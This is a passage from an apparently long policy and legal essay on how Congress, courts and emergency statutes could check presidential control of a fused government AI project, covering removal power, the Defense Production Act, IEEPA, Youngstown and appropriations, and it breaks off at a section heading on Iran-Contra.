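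The arguments of Hamilton, Posner and Vermeule, and Aschenbrenner all depend on the president needing other people. Hamilton trusted a single executive partly because one man alone "cannot unite so great a mass of influence". In Posner and Vermeule's account, the president seeks public support to get things from Congress, and in Aschenbrenner's, generals can refuse orders. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, argues that automating government would remove such restraints, which nobody had to write down because human employees supplied them.

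A defender can reply that presidents would still need many people. For example, states and counties run American elections, and their staff don't work for the president. Critics can repeat Huq's 2012 question of why a president free of legal limits would care about opposition that takes no institutional form. Tens of thousands of Americans marched against the Iraq War in 2003 without changing the policy. Public opinion could still restrain presidents after government is automated if it influences them directly. But if it works only through legislators, officials and soldiers who can withhold their help, it weakens with each one the president can do without.

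## Who inside the executive would command the project

Even the single executive Hamilton defended has to act through other people. In a fused project, an official below the president would approve training runs, decide which agencies got access and deal with accidents. Which official does this affects whether the Senate has a say in the appointment and how easily Congress can find out what the project is doing.

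### Five possible seats of command

The White House staff, the National Security Council (NSC), a civilian department, an independent commission or a military command could run the project. The bodies named in the table are examples, and a different department would involve different committees.

| Seat of command | Who appoints and dismisses its head | Senate confirmation | Testimony to Congress | Main committees | Inspector general |
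|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President and White House staff | Voters elect the president, who hires and fires the staff at will | Not for most aides | Senior aides usually decline | No specialised committee; the House and Senate oversight committees | None |
| National Security Council | The president chairs it and picks the national security adviser | Not for the adviser; yes for the cabinet secretaries who attend | The adviser usually declines; the secretaries appear | Armed Services, Intelligence and the foreign affairs committees | None |
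| Civilian department (Energy) | President, at will | Yes | Routine | Senate Energy and Natural Resources; House Energy and Commerce | Its own |
| Independent commission (Federal Trade Commission) | President; at will since June 2026 | Yes, for every member | Routine | Senate Commerce; House Energy and Commerce | Its own |
| Military command (Cyber Command) | President, who can relieve the commander | Yes | Routine, partly in closed session | Armed Services | The Defense Department's |

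The president can remove the head of any of the five bodies that could run the project, so moving it from one to another affects what Congress can learn more than who is in charge. A cabinet secretary testifies at hearings because the department needs money from Congress every year. If the Energy Department ran the project, an inspector general would also have a legal right to its records. If the White House took over the same machines and staff, both the secretary's testimony and the inspector general's right to the records would be lost.

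A military command is more open to congressional oversight than its reputation suggests. The Senate confirms its commander, and the Armed Services committees write a defence policy law every year. Orders normally pass from the president through two Senate-confirmed officials, the defence secretary and then the commander, before they reach whatever the command operates. But the statute that sets out this chain begins "unless otherwise directed by the President", so a president could leave the secretary out.

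### The trouble with White House staff

White House aides are the hardest officials for Congress to reach. The Senate doesn't confirm the chief of staff or the national security adviser, so it can't use a confirmation hearing to make them promise to testify later. Since 1971 the Justice Department has maintained that Congress cannot compel a president's closest advisers to appear at all. Federal trial judges rejected that claim in 2008 and 2019, but the Supreme Court has never settled the question, and delay favours the White House. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019. He didn't answer its questions until June 2021, behind closed doors and after the president he had served left office.

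The White House staff also has no inspector general. Citizens and journalists can use the Freedom of Information Act to request documents from departments, but not from the president's close advisers or the National Security Council.

Congress still has some power over White House aides. It funds their salaries, and in 2016 it capped the NSC's policy staff at 200 people. It can also create posts close to the president that require Senate confirmation, as it did with the national cyber director. An aide who defies a congressional subpoena can go to prison, as Peter Navarro did for four months in 2024. But the Justice Department has to bring the prosecution, and it charged Navarro only after the president he served had left office.

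Aides are also legally weak because statutes give most powers to named officials elsewhere. The commerce secretary restricts exports, and the defence secretary awards military contracts. An aide who wants either done has to persuade or pressure an official whom Congress can question. In the mid-1980s NSC staff tried to act without such officials, secretly arranging arms sales to Iran and passing some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua after Congress had cut off military aid to them. The scheme needed middlemen, pilots and bank accounts, and it collapsed in 1986. Aides might need fewer helpers if they could instruct an AI project's systems directly.

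Presidents need candid advice, and people who expect to repeat a conversation under oath tend to be less candid. That seems a good reason not to make advisers testify to Congress if they only advise. It is much less persuasive for an aide who runs a programme, because Congress is then asking what the government did rather than what somebody recommended.

### The unitary executive and the power to dismiss

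The unitary executive theory holds that all executive power belongs to the president, who may therefore direct and dismiss anyone who exercises it. The theory rests on the opening words of Article II of the Constitution, which give "the executive Power" to one president. Its modest form covers only dismissal. A bolder form would let the president personally make decisions that a statute assigns to a subordinate.

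The power to dismiss officials gives a president most of what the bolder version would, though slowly and in public. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general refused and left office, as did his deputy, before the next official in line carried out the order. The outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency.

Courts have argued for a century over the president's power to dismiss officials. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court upheld President Woodrow Wilson's firing of a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it ruled against Franklin Roosevelt's firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection. Roosevelt had not cited inefficiency, neglect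 of duty or malfeasance, the reasons the statute allowed. The justices held that Congress could protect the commission's members because their work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Congress then created many more agencies on the assumption that they would have some independence from the White House, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) recounts.

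Later justices found the distinction hard to defend. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) they conceded in passing that the FTC's powers would now count as executive "at least to some degree". They then narrowed the precedent without overruling it, refusing to extend it to an accounting board in 2010 and to the single director of a consumer finance agency in 2020.

In March 2025 Donald Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct, but told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a wider effort to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists. Slaughter sued, and a district judge reinstated her under the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor*. An appeals court refused to suspend that decision, but the Supreme Court suspended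 it and took the case before the appeals court had finished. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled for the president by six votes to three and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts's argument for the majority runs roughly as follows:

1. The Constitution gives executive power to one person, so that voters know whom to blame.
2. That person can't do the work alone and has to rely on subordinates.
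3. A president can answer for subordinates only if free to dismiss them.
4. An agency that carries out a law against private parties uses executive power, and the FTC does so when it makes rules, judges cases and sues companies.
5. The president must therefore be able to dismiss its members at will.

Much of this is Hamilton's case for a single executive in *The Federalist 70*, which Roberts quotes. He adds that "independent" agencies are never free of politics, because weakening the president's hold on them strengthens Congress's. He bases this partly on a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now on the Court and joined the dissent.

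Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that dissent, which Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson also joined. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), she argued that the Constitution has no clause on removing officials, that the convention that drafted it never debated the subject, and that Congress has set up independent agencies since 1887. She expected "chaos" in the lower courts, which must now work out what happens to specialised courts, lower-ranking officers and civil servants.

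The ruling gives presidents more control over officials but doesn't expand those officials' powers. If a statute forbids a commission to do something, the president can't get around the ban by replacing the commissioners. But the ruling makes one premise of the argument about presidential control of a fused project much easier to satisfy, because the president could probably remove the project's leaders for disagreeing, whichever executive body Congress put in charge.

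### What is left of an independent AI commission

In mid-June 2026 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that often criticises the administration, pointed out in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test and perhaps license advanced models. Less than two weeks later, the Supreme Court removed much of the independence such an authority would have had.

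If Congress set up a commission that could refuse a company permission to train or release a model, the president could almost certainly dismiss the commissioners at will under current law, because licensing a company means enforcing a law against a private party. The justices left more room for bodies that only investigate and inform Congress, so Congress could probably protect commissioners from dismissal if their commission only inspected labs and reported what it found. But that commission couldn't order anyone to stop.

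The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the obvious exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled against Trump over his attempt to fire Cook, one of the bank's governors. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' job protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls it a narrow ruling that the administration had failed to let her argue her case. The two readings are fairly compatible, since a right to be heard does little to protect a governor if the president can fire her without a good reason. Neither makes similar protection likely for an AI regulator, because the Federal Reserve can trace its role to national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, and no AI regulator has a comparable history.

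Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board would approve training runs in the government's own project instead of regulating companies. *Slaughter* did not decide whether the president could fire the members of such a board. But deciding how a presidential project should proceed looks at least as executive as suing a company over its advertising, and a project with military uses would also involve the president's powers as commander-in-chief. It would be unwise to design the board on the assumption that the president couldn't fire members for voting against a training run.

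Congress could still make firing board members less useful to a president. The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that survive the ruling, including Senate confirmation, quorums (a minimum number of members who must be present) and supermajority votes. For example, a law could forbid any training run above a certain size unless five members of a seven-seat board approve it. A president could fire the members who object, but would gain no yes votes until the Senate confirmed replacements. The threshold would have to count all seven seats, because if it counted only sitting members, a president could remove the other party's members and let the rest decide, as Trump did at the FTC.

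Such a rule could leave the board unable to act in an emergency, a risk the Congressional Research Service warns about with these devices in general. A hostile Senate could also halt the project by refusing to confirm anyone. The rule works only as long as the people who run the computers treat the missing approval as a reason to stop.

Congress would also need to plan for losing in court. When the justices have found a job protection unconstitutional, they have usually struck out that clause and left the agency's powers intact. A licensing commission meant to restrain the president could therefore end up under the president's control. Congress could guard against this by writing into the law that the commission's powers lapse if a court strikes down its members' job protections. Taking the powers back later would be harder because, as Justice Neil Gorsuch observed in his separate opinion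 in *Slaughter*, a president would probably veto the attempt.

### The arrangements of 2026

Nobody in the US government commanded an AI lab in December 2026. The administration had instead set up three overlapping arrangements, and the official who came closest to giving a lab orders that year worked outside all three.

The order of 2 June on early access to unreleased models spreads the work across several of the seats in the table. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, jointly design the tests and the voluntary framework in consultation with White House staff. The central judgement, which models qualify, belongs to the director of the NSA, a military agency whose work is classified. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the director was given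 this decision even though the Commerce Department already ran a voluntary testing programme.

That judgement has limited effect. Under the White House order, the director can declare a model "covered" but can't demand a copy of it or postpone its release. CISA can issue binding directives, but only to civilian federal agencies. If the 30 days run out while officials are still worried, a developer can apparently release the model anyway, though the Brennan Center expected companies to fear retaliation if they did. The Center also doubted that the agencies could do the work. CISA had lost a third of its staff and had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office.

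The order's history shows that a person can influence policy without an official post. Trump rejected an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days for review, because he thought it would hold back innovation. According to media reports cited by the Brennan Center, David Sacks was instrumental in delaying the order and dropped his opposition once the review period fell to 30 days. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had given up his post as the White House's AI adviser in March. Private citizens who advise the president informally don't need Senate confirmation and aren't subject to oversight by an inspector general.

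Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security improvised a restriction on Fable 5, directing Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from that model and from Mythos 5. Nobody could have imposed this restriction under the order, which gives Commerce only a consultative role. The bureau relied instead on its statutory power to control exports of sensitive technology. Telling Anthropic whom not to serve is a serious power over a company with customers abroad, but it is far from command authority, because an export order doesn't determine what a lab trains or put its model to work for the president.

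On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (CP24, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The promised audits include one by an independent outside auditor, and a committee of each company's board is to read the reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as one page long and deliberately light. Trump called it "morally binding", but it gives no official the power to enforce it. Its only reference to legislation is a line that it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. The auditors would answer to each company, so on its own the accord adds little to what Congress or the president can find out.

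The Super Intelligence Force is the closest thing to a central command. Its name follows another order of 29 September, which told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump announced the force on social media on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) reports that the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries were also to serve, and that Sacks returned as an outside adviser.

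The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the next day that Trump had not said what powers the force would have. Its assignments are those of a planning body. Its charter requires it to prepare responses to AI-enabled threats while avoiding overregulation, and Riley reports that its recommendations will concern powers the agencies already hold. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the force first met officially on 15 October and adopted the charter. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, on biosecurity and dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability", and discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government of breaches and jailbreaks, while Clayton and the national cyber director handle the accord. The 120 days end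 around 12 February 2027, so the report was not yet due in early December.

The force's leaders told companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The force can't punish companies for either, but its members run agencies that can hurt them. The Pentagon can withhold contracts, and the FTC can investigate and sue. The president can now dismiss any FTC commissioner who objects to putting pressure on a lab, which would have been unlawful under the precedent that stood until June. The force could come to direct the labs through a series of such agency decisions, without anyone giving it formal command.

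Congress would have trouble following those decisions. Clayton and the three vice chairs hold posts that require Senate confirmation, and committees can call them to testify about their own agencies. But the Senate confirmed Clayton in July to oversee intelligence, more than two months before the force existed, and it has never voted on anyone to run AI policy. His main job is overseen by the Intelligence committees, which do much of their work in secret. If they asked what the force had recommended, he could say this was confidential advice to the president. He reports to Wiles, a White House aide.

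## Emergency powers over AI companies

No official could order an AI lab to work for the government under the arrangements of 2026. A president who wanted that power could ask Congress for a new law, or could try to assemble it from three old ones: the Defense Production Act of 1950, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The steps might go roughly like this:

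1. The Pentagon places priority orders with the labs, which must then serve it before other customers.
2. The president directs scarce chips and data-centre capacity to the labs that cooperate.
3. Those labs sign a joint agreement that protects them from antitrust suits while they pool their work.
4. The president declares an emergency over a foreign threat and restricts the other labs' dealings with foreign customers and investors.
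5. The president orders a lab that still refuses to retrain its model or hand over the weights.

Agencies routinely place priority orders. No president is known to have compelled a company to hand over anything like model weights, and the legal basis for doing so is much weaker.

| Power | Trigger | Chips and computing | Contracts | Staff | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, compulsory orders | President judges it necessary for national defence | Yes | Yes | Can't make anyone work | Disputed |
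| Defense Production Act, voluntary agreements | President finds a threat to national defence | By consent | By consent | By consent | By consent |
| National Emergencies Act | President declares an emergency | Nothing by itself | Nothing by itself | Unlocks the call-up of military reservists | Nothing by itself |
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a mainly foreign threat | Imports, exports and foreign-owned equipment | Deals involving foreigners | Can't make anyone work | Can block transfers abroad; no clear power to take them |

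### Orders, allocation and agreements

A president can use the Defense Production Act's compulsory powers without declaring an emergency, by deeming an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, so responding to a serious cyber attack would easily qualify. Administrations also interpret the term broadly. In October 2026, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported that the administration was using the act's funding to raise petrol and diesel output.

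Rozenshtein calls priority orders the act's workhorse. Applied to AI, they put the government ahead of other customers for the same product everyone else buys. Under the same section of the act, a president can also make a company accept a contract it doesn't want, and can allocate materials, services and facilities among users. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War.

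According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a president can control how a material reaches the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and critical, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. A president might not find it hard to show this for advanced AI chips. Hastings-Woodhouse's suggestion that the government could monopolise computing also relies on the allocation power. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whose work Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used this power since the 1950s. Nobody knows how broadly a court would let a president use it.

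The act does not let a president seize a lab. It once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that expire in 1953, along with powers over wages, prices, labour disputes and credit, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The act also does not let a president conscript engineers. It provides for a reserve of industry executives who can join the government in a crisis, but they are volunteers. Engineers who dislike a compulsory order can resign, and if a president obtained a model's weights but lost the staff, few people would know how to improve it.

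Whether the act covers a model's weights depends largely on whether they count as something the lab already supplies. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may normally reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Most leading labs sell access to a model but keep its weights, so an order for the weights looks like an order for a new product. Some agencies have interpreted the act as covering new products too. Baker counters that Congress would have granted such a power explicitly if it had meant to.

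An order to retrain a model would face the same objection and a constitutional one. The government could point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. The company could answer that training decisions are a form of expression, so the First Amendment bars the government from dictating them. Rozenshtein considers that question unsettled. He compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one magistrate judge refused to order. The FBI relied on a much vaguer statute, so the government would start from a stronger position against a lab.

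Voluntary agreements get less attention but might do more to create a fused project. A president can invite competing companies to plan and work together, and the act gives them a defence against antitrust suits. The government used such agreements to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. The attorney general must approve each agreement after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and since *Slaughter* the president can dismiss both at will. Labs can refuse to sign, but a lab that expects a compulsory order if it refuses has little real choice.

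### A power that expires

Most of the Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress renews it, which Taxpayers for Common Sense says Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. The provisions on voluntary agreements are among the permanent exceptions. The temporary provisions lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, but they can arguably keep placing priority orders under old ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A lapse might therefore have little effect on an administration that had already signed broad contracts with the labs.

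In early December 2026 the act was days from expiring again, because the stopgap spending law in the Congressional Record (2026) had extended it only to 11 December. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that legislators expected another stopgap lasting until February or March, which would be an obvious place for another extension. Congress has unusual leverage because it can end the compulsory powers by doing nothing, and a president can't veto inaction. But to use that leverage, members have to hold up a power that the armed forces rely on for ordinary supplies, and the extension is often part of a bill that keeps the whole government open. The September stopgap passed by 90 votes to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

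A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would renew the act for five years but restrict its compulsory powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. No senator had introduced a matching bill by August. The restriction would end routine use of the powers but would do little to stop a determined president, who can declare a national emergency alone.

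### What officials threatened in 2026

The Biden administration had already used the Defense Production Act on AI companies, but only to make them report on their training runs and safety tests. Republicans called even that "overreach". Hegseth's threat to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026 went much further. According to Grantham-Philips, in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, officials said the act could give the military broader authority to use Anthropic's products without the company's approval. Officials also threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, but Rozenshtein points out that it is difficult to argue that a product is both a danger to the armed forces and so essential that the government must compel its supply.

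Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, objected. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Warren as saying that Congress had not passed the act to help officials "extort American companies". The act regularly comes up for renewal, and the two senators warned that using it in this way would break the bipartisan support it depends on.

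Hegseth never carried out the threat, but it may still have helped him. Baker observes that officials can sometimes get a result through consultation just because they might have the authority to act. Other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by then. If a lab gives in to a legally doubtful threat, no court rules on it, and the next lab has no decision to rely on.

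### Declaring an emergency, and ending one

The National Emergencies Act doesn't define an emergency. A president declares one, publishes the declaration and names the statutes they will use. The declaration lets the president use more than a hundred provisions in other laws, but gives no direct power over an AI company by itself. One provision lets the president call up military reservists, who include a handful of people in the industry. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers, including OpenAI's chief product officer at the time.

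Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to bring emergencies under control. Each emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and originally the two houses could end one at any time by a joint vote that the president couldn't veto. The Supreme Court ruled against such votes in 1983, and since then Congress has needed a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 the House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds it needed to override him.

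A congressional majority that supports the president can prevent a vote on ending an emergency. The National Emergencies Act sets deadlines in calendar days for considering a resolution to end one. In March 2025, the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days for the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico, so the deadline never arrived.

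Presidents can renew an emergency easily by comparison. Rozenshtein counted more than 40 continuing emergencies in October 2025. One that would matter a good deal to an AI lab is the emergency over malicious foreign cyber activity, which Barack Obama declared in 2015 and presidents of both parties have since renewed. A president might therefore not need to declare a new emergency in a cyber crisis.

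### IEEPA and the tariff case

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) applies only if a president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. The president may then block, regulate, compel or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president could use these powers to stop an AI company's chip imports, freeze a foreign investor's stake in it or bar it from serving customers in a named country.

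The president can't use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act on property that is purely American. Foreign state funds have invested in several US labs, and a government lawyer might argue that this gives foreigners an interest in the weights. The argument is weak, because shareholders own part of a company, not its assets. The power to confiscate property is narrower still. A 2001 amendment allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only against foreigners who took part. Congress has also exempted "informational materials" from the act, which helped TikTok block Trump's restrictions in two federal courts in 2020. A lab could try to use this exemption to protect a chatbot's answers to foreign users.

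The U.S. Supreme Court set a further limit on 20 February 2026, when it ruled by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used the act to impose tariffs that at one point reached 145% on most Chinese goods. Small businesses and twelve states sued. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that they were not enough to support such a power. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, the act's long list of powers doesn't mention tariffs, and no earlier president had read the act as authorising them in nearly fifty years.

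The six justices disagreed about part of the reasoning. Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires a president who claims a power of great economic or political importance to point to clear permission from Congress. They said the doctrine applies to emergency statutes too. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case.

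### The steel seizure of 1952

The leading case on taking over private industry predates both emergency statutes. In early 1952, during the Korean War, US steel companies refused to raise wages unless the government, which then controlled prices, let them charge much more for steel. The steelworkers' union called a strike for 9 April. President Harry Truman chose not to ask a court to delay it for 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a labour law that Congress had passed over his veto. The union had already postponed the strike for longer than that at his request.

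On the evening of 8 April, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the government, and the workers stayed at their jobs. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress neither approved nor reversed it.

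The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them, and on 2 June, less than eight weeks after the seizure, the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's order must rest on a statute or on the Constitution. Two statutes did allow seizures, one of them the Defense Production Act with its original requisition power, but the government admitted that it hadn't met their conditions. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes. The Court also held that the president's command of the armed forces in Korea did not extend to running factories at home.

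Chief Justice Fred Vinson and two other dissenters answered that troops needed steel, that earlier presidents had seized plants, and that Truman was only keeping the mills open until Congress decided what to do. Truman returned the mills the same day. The workers then struck for 53 days.

Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson. As Roosevelt's attorney general, Jackson had defended the seizure of an aircraft factory in 1941, so he knew the government's case from the inside. He sorted presidential acts into three categories:

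1. The president acts with Congress's express or implied permission. Presidential power is then at its greatest, because it includes everything Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on the office's own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory.
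3. The president acts against Congress's express or implied will. Power is then "at its lowest ebb", and the order stands only if the Constitution gives the president a power that Congress can't limit.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had set procedures for taking over industry and Truman had followed none of them.

### An order to hand over the weights

Suppose a foreign government's AI agents have shut down part of the American power grid. A lab has an unreleased model that is unusually good at finding the flaws the attackers are using. The lab offers to run the model on its own machines for the government. The president refuses and orders the lab to deliver the model's weights by midnight.

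If Congress had passed a law allowing presidents to take copies of frontier models during a cyber emergency, the order would fall into Jackson's first category, and the lab could hardly dispute the president's power to issue it. The lab could seek compensation, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property for which the government must pay. But a company usually has to let the government take its trade secrets first and sue afterwards.

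The order might also reach the first category without a new law if the lab already installs its models on classified government servers. The president could then claim that it is a priority order for one more installation of an existing product. Another possible basis is a 1948 statute that still lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. It is one of the two statutes whose conditions Truman's lawyers couldn't meet. The statute covers "articles or materials", so a judge would have to decide whether a computer file is either.

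Suppose that the Defense Production Act has lapsed in a budget dispute, Congress is in recess, and the order expires as soon as legislators return. The president would claim a constitutional duty to defend the country against an attack in progress. This case fits the second category best, and the president might well win because the order would be short-lived and Congress would not have refused anything.

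The same order would be much harder to defend if the act were in force and the president ignored its limits, or if Congress had recently voted down a bill on seizing weights. Under the law as it stood in early December 2026, the lab could also make a good argument that Congress once gave presidents a power to requisition property under the act, let it expire in 1953 and never restored it. That history resembles Congress's rejection of a proposal in 1947, which counted against Truman, and would put the order in the third category. The government would reply that legislators in 1953 had no view about model weights. The lab seems to have the stronger argument, though a judge might prefer the second category.

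The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) wouldn't give the president much power over an American AI lab. A foreign attack would easily meet the act's requirement of a foreign threat, but the act applies to property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and the model weights belong to an American company. The president could use the act to forbid the lab to send the weights abroad.

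### Whether Congress would grant the power itself

Congress could put orders like this one in the first category by granting presidents broad emergency powers over AI. Rozenshtein expects AI crises to enlarge presidential power through existing authorities, because a president can act before Congress reacts and courts usually defer. But two conditions he describes would also favour a new grant: China is the one threat on which both parties agree, and an AI race could easily become a permanent emergency. Congress has acted quickly before. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it authorised the use of military force, and the authorisation was still in effect two decades later. The House committee's unanimous vote to narrow the Defense Production Act suggests some reluctance to give presidents more power, but a vote held just after an attack might go differently.

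Courts might still read such a grant narrowly because the economic stakes are large, as *Learning Resources* seems to suggest. But the case offers AI companies limited protection. Only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for powers of this scale, and The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) argues that the doctrine now appears more tenuous. Tariffs are also taxes, which the Constitution assigns to Congress, whereas the Defense Production Act exists to let presidents direct industry. Rozenshtein thinks the doctrine would count most against demands that go well beyond priority access to existing products, such as a demand to retrain a model. That seems right, but the doctrine protects labs only when a president stretches an old statute to cover AI. If Congress clearly authorised the seizure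 of model weights, the doctrine would not prevent it.

A president can also accomplish a lot before losing in court. The government had collected more than $200 billion in tariffs by the time the Court ruled them unlawful. The government can refund that money, but a lab that won its case could not reliably confirm that officials had deleted every copy of its model weights.

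## Congress's control of the money

Only Congress can appropriate money, so collecting $200 billion in tariffs did not entitle the president to spend it. Congress could stop paying for a fused AI project without proving that anyone had broken the law, but that would restrain the president only if the project needed congressional funding.

### How appropriations bind a programme

Each appropriation has a set purpose, so money for barracks can't buy AI chips. The Pentagon also has limited time to commit the money, usually one year for operations, two for research and three for buying weapons. The Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. The Antideficiency Act makes deliberate overspending a crime and bars officials from accepting most voluntary services. Another statute requires them to deposit money from outside sources in the Treasury. An agency therefore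 can't normally replace a lost appropriation with a donation.

Congress also attaches conditions, known as riders, to the annual defence and intelligence bills. A typical rider forbids an agency to spend its funds on a named purpose. Congress could pay for the project's computers but forbid anyone to use them to monitor Americans. Officials' salaries come from the same bills, so the ban would also cover their working time. A president can veto a bill that contains a rider but cannot veto a refusal to fund, because either house can block an appropriation by not passing it.

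Courts have traditionally played a small part in enforcing Congress's control of spending. Brookings' *GAO's role in appropriations oversight* points out that misspending often injures nobody in particular, so nobody can sue. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (Bagenstos 2026) says agencies have obeyed mainly because legislators could punish them in the next year's appropriations bill. That threat works when an agency has to ask Congress for more money and legislators can see what it spends.

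### The seven members who knew about the bomb

The Manhattan Project's managers at first used money from a War Department account called "Expediting Production" and funds that Congress had given the Army Corps of Engineers, according to *Manhattan district* (Patterson, 1945), a memo from the under secretary of war to the secretary, Henry Stimson.

By 1944 the Manhattan Project needed more money than officials could divert. On 18 February, Stimson, army chief George Marshall and scientist Vannevar Bush briefed House leaders Sam Rayburn, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. In June, Stimson and Bush briefed senators Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. The briefings reached seven of Congress's 531 members. Congress approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production", and New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the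 Manhattan Project*, found no floor debate about the item in either house.

The project's size still attracted attention. By February 1945 it employed about 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion. Albert Engel, a Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, told Patterson that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson recommended showing Engel rough costs for land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him for the time being. The War Department had already refused to let a Senate committee under Harry Truman visit the site in Washington State. Engel toured the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, after Truman became president and approved the trip. The bomb cost about $2 billion in all, or roughly $35 billion in 2026 prices.

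Stimson had to go to Congress, and the seven members could have refused him. Secrecy therefore reduced the check to a few people without removing it. But they had little basis for refusing. Thomas later wrote that he had never heard the word "fission" before the meeting, and none of the seven could ask an independent expert.

A similar item could be placed in the classified part of today's budget, perhaps inside a special access programme. The government publishes its total intelligence spending, which exceeds $100 billion a year, but few details. An AI project costing tens of billions a year would be hard to hide there, but the hidden item could be much smaller if a company had already paid for the data centres.

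### Iran-Contra and money from outside the budget

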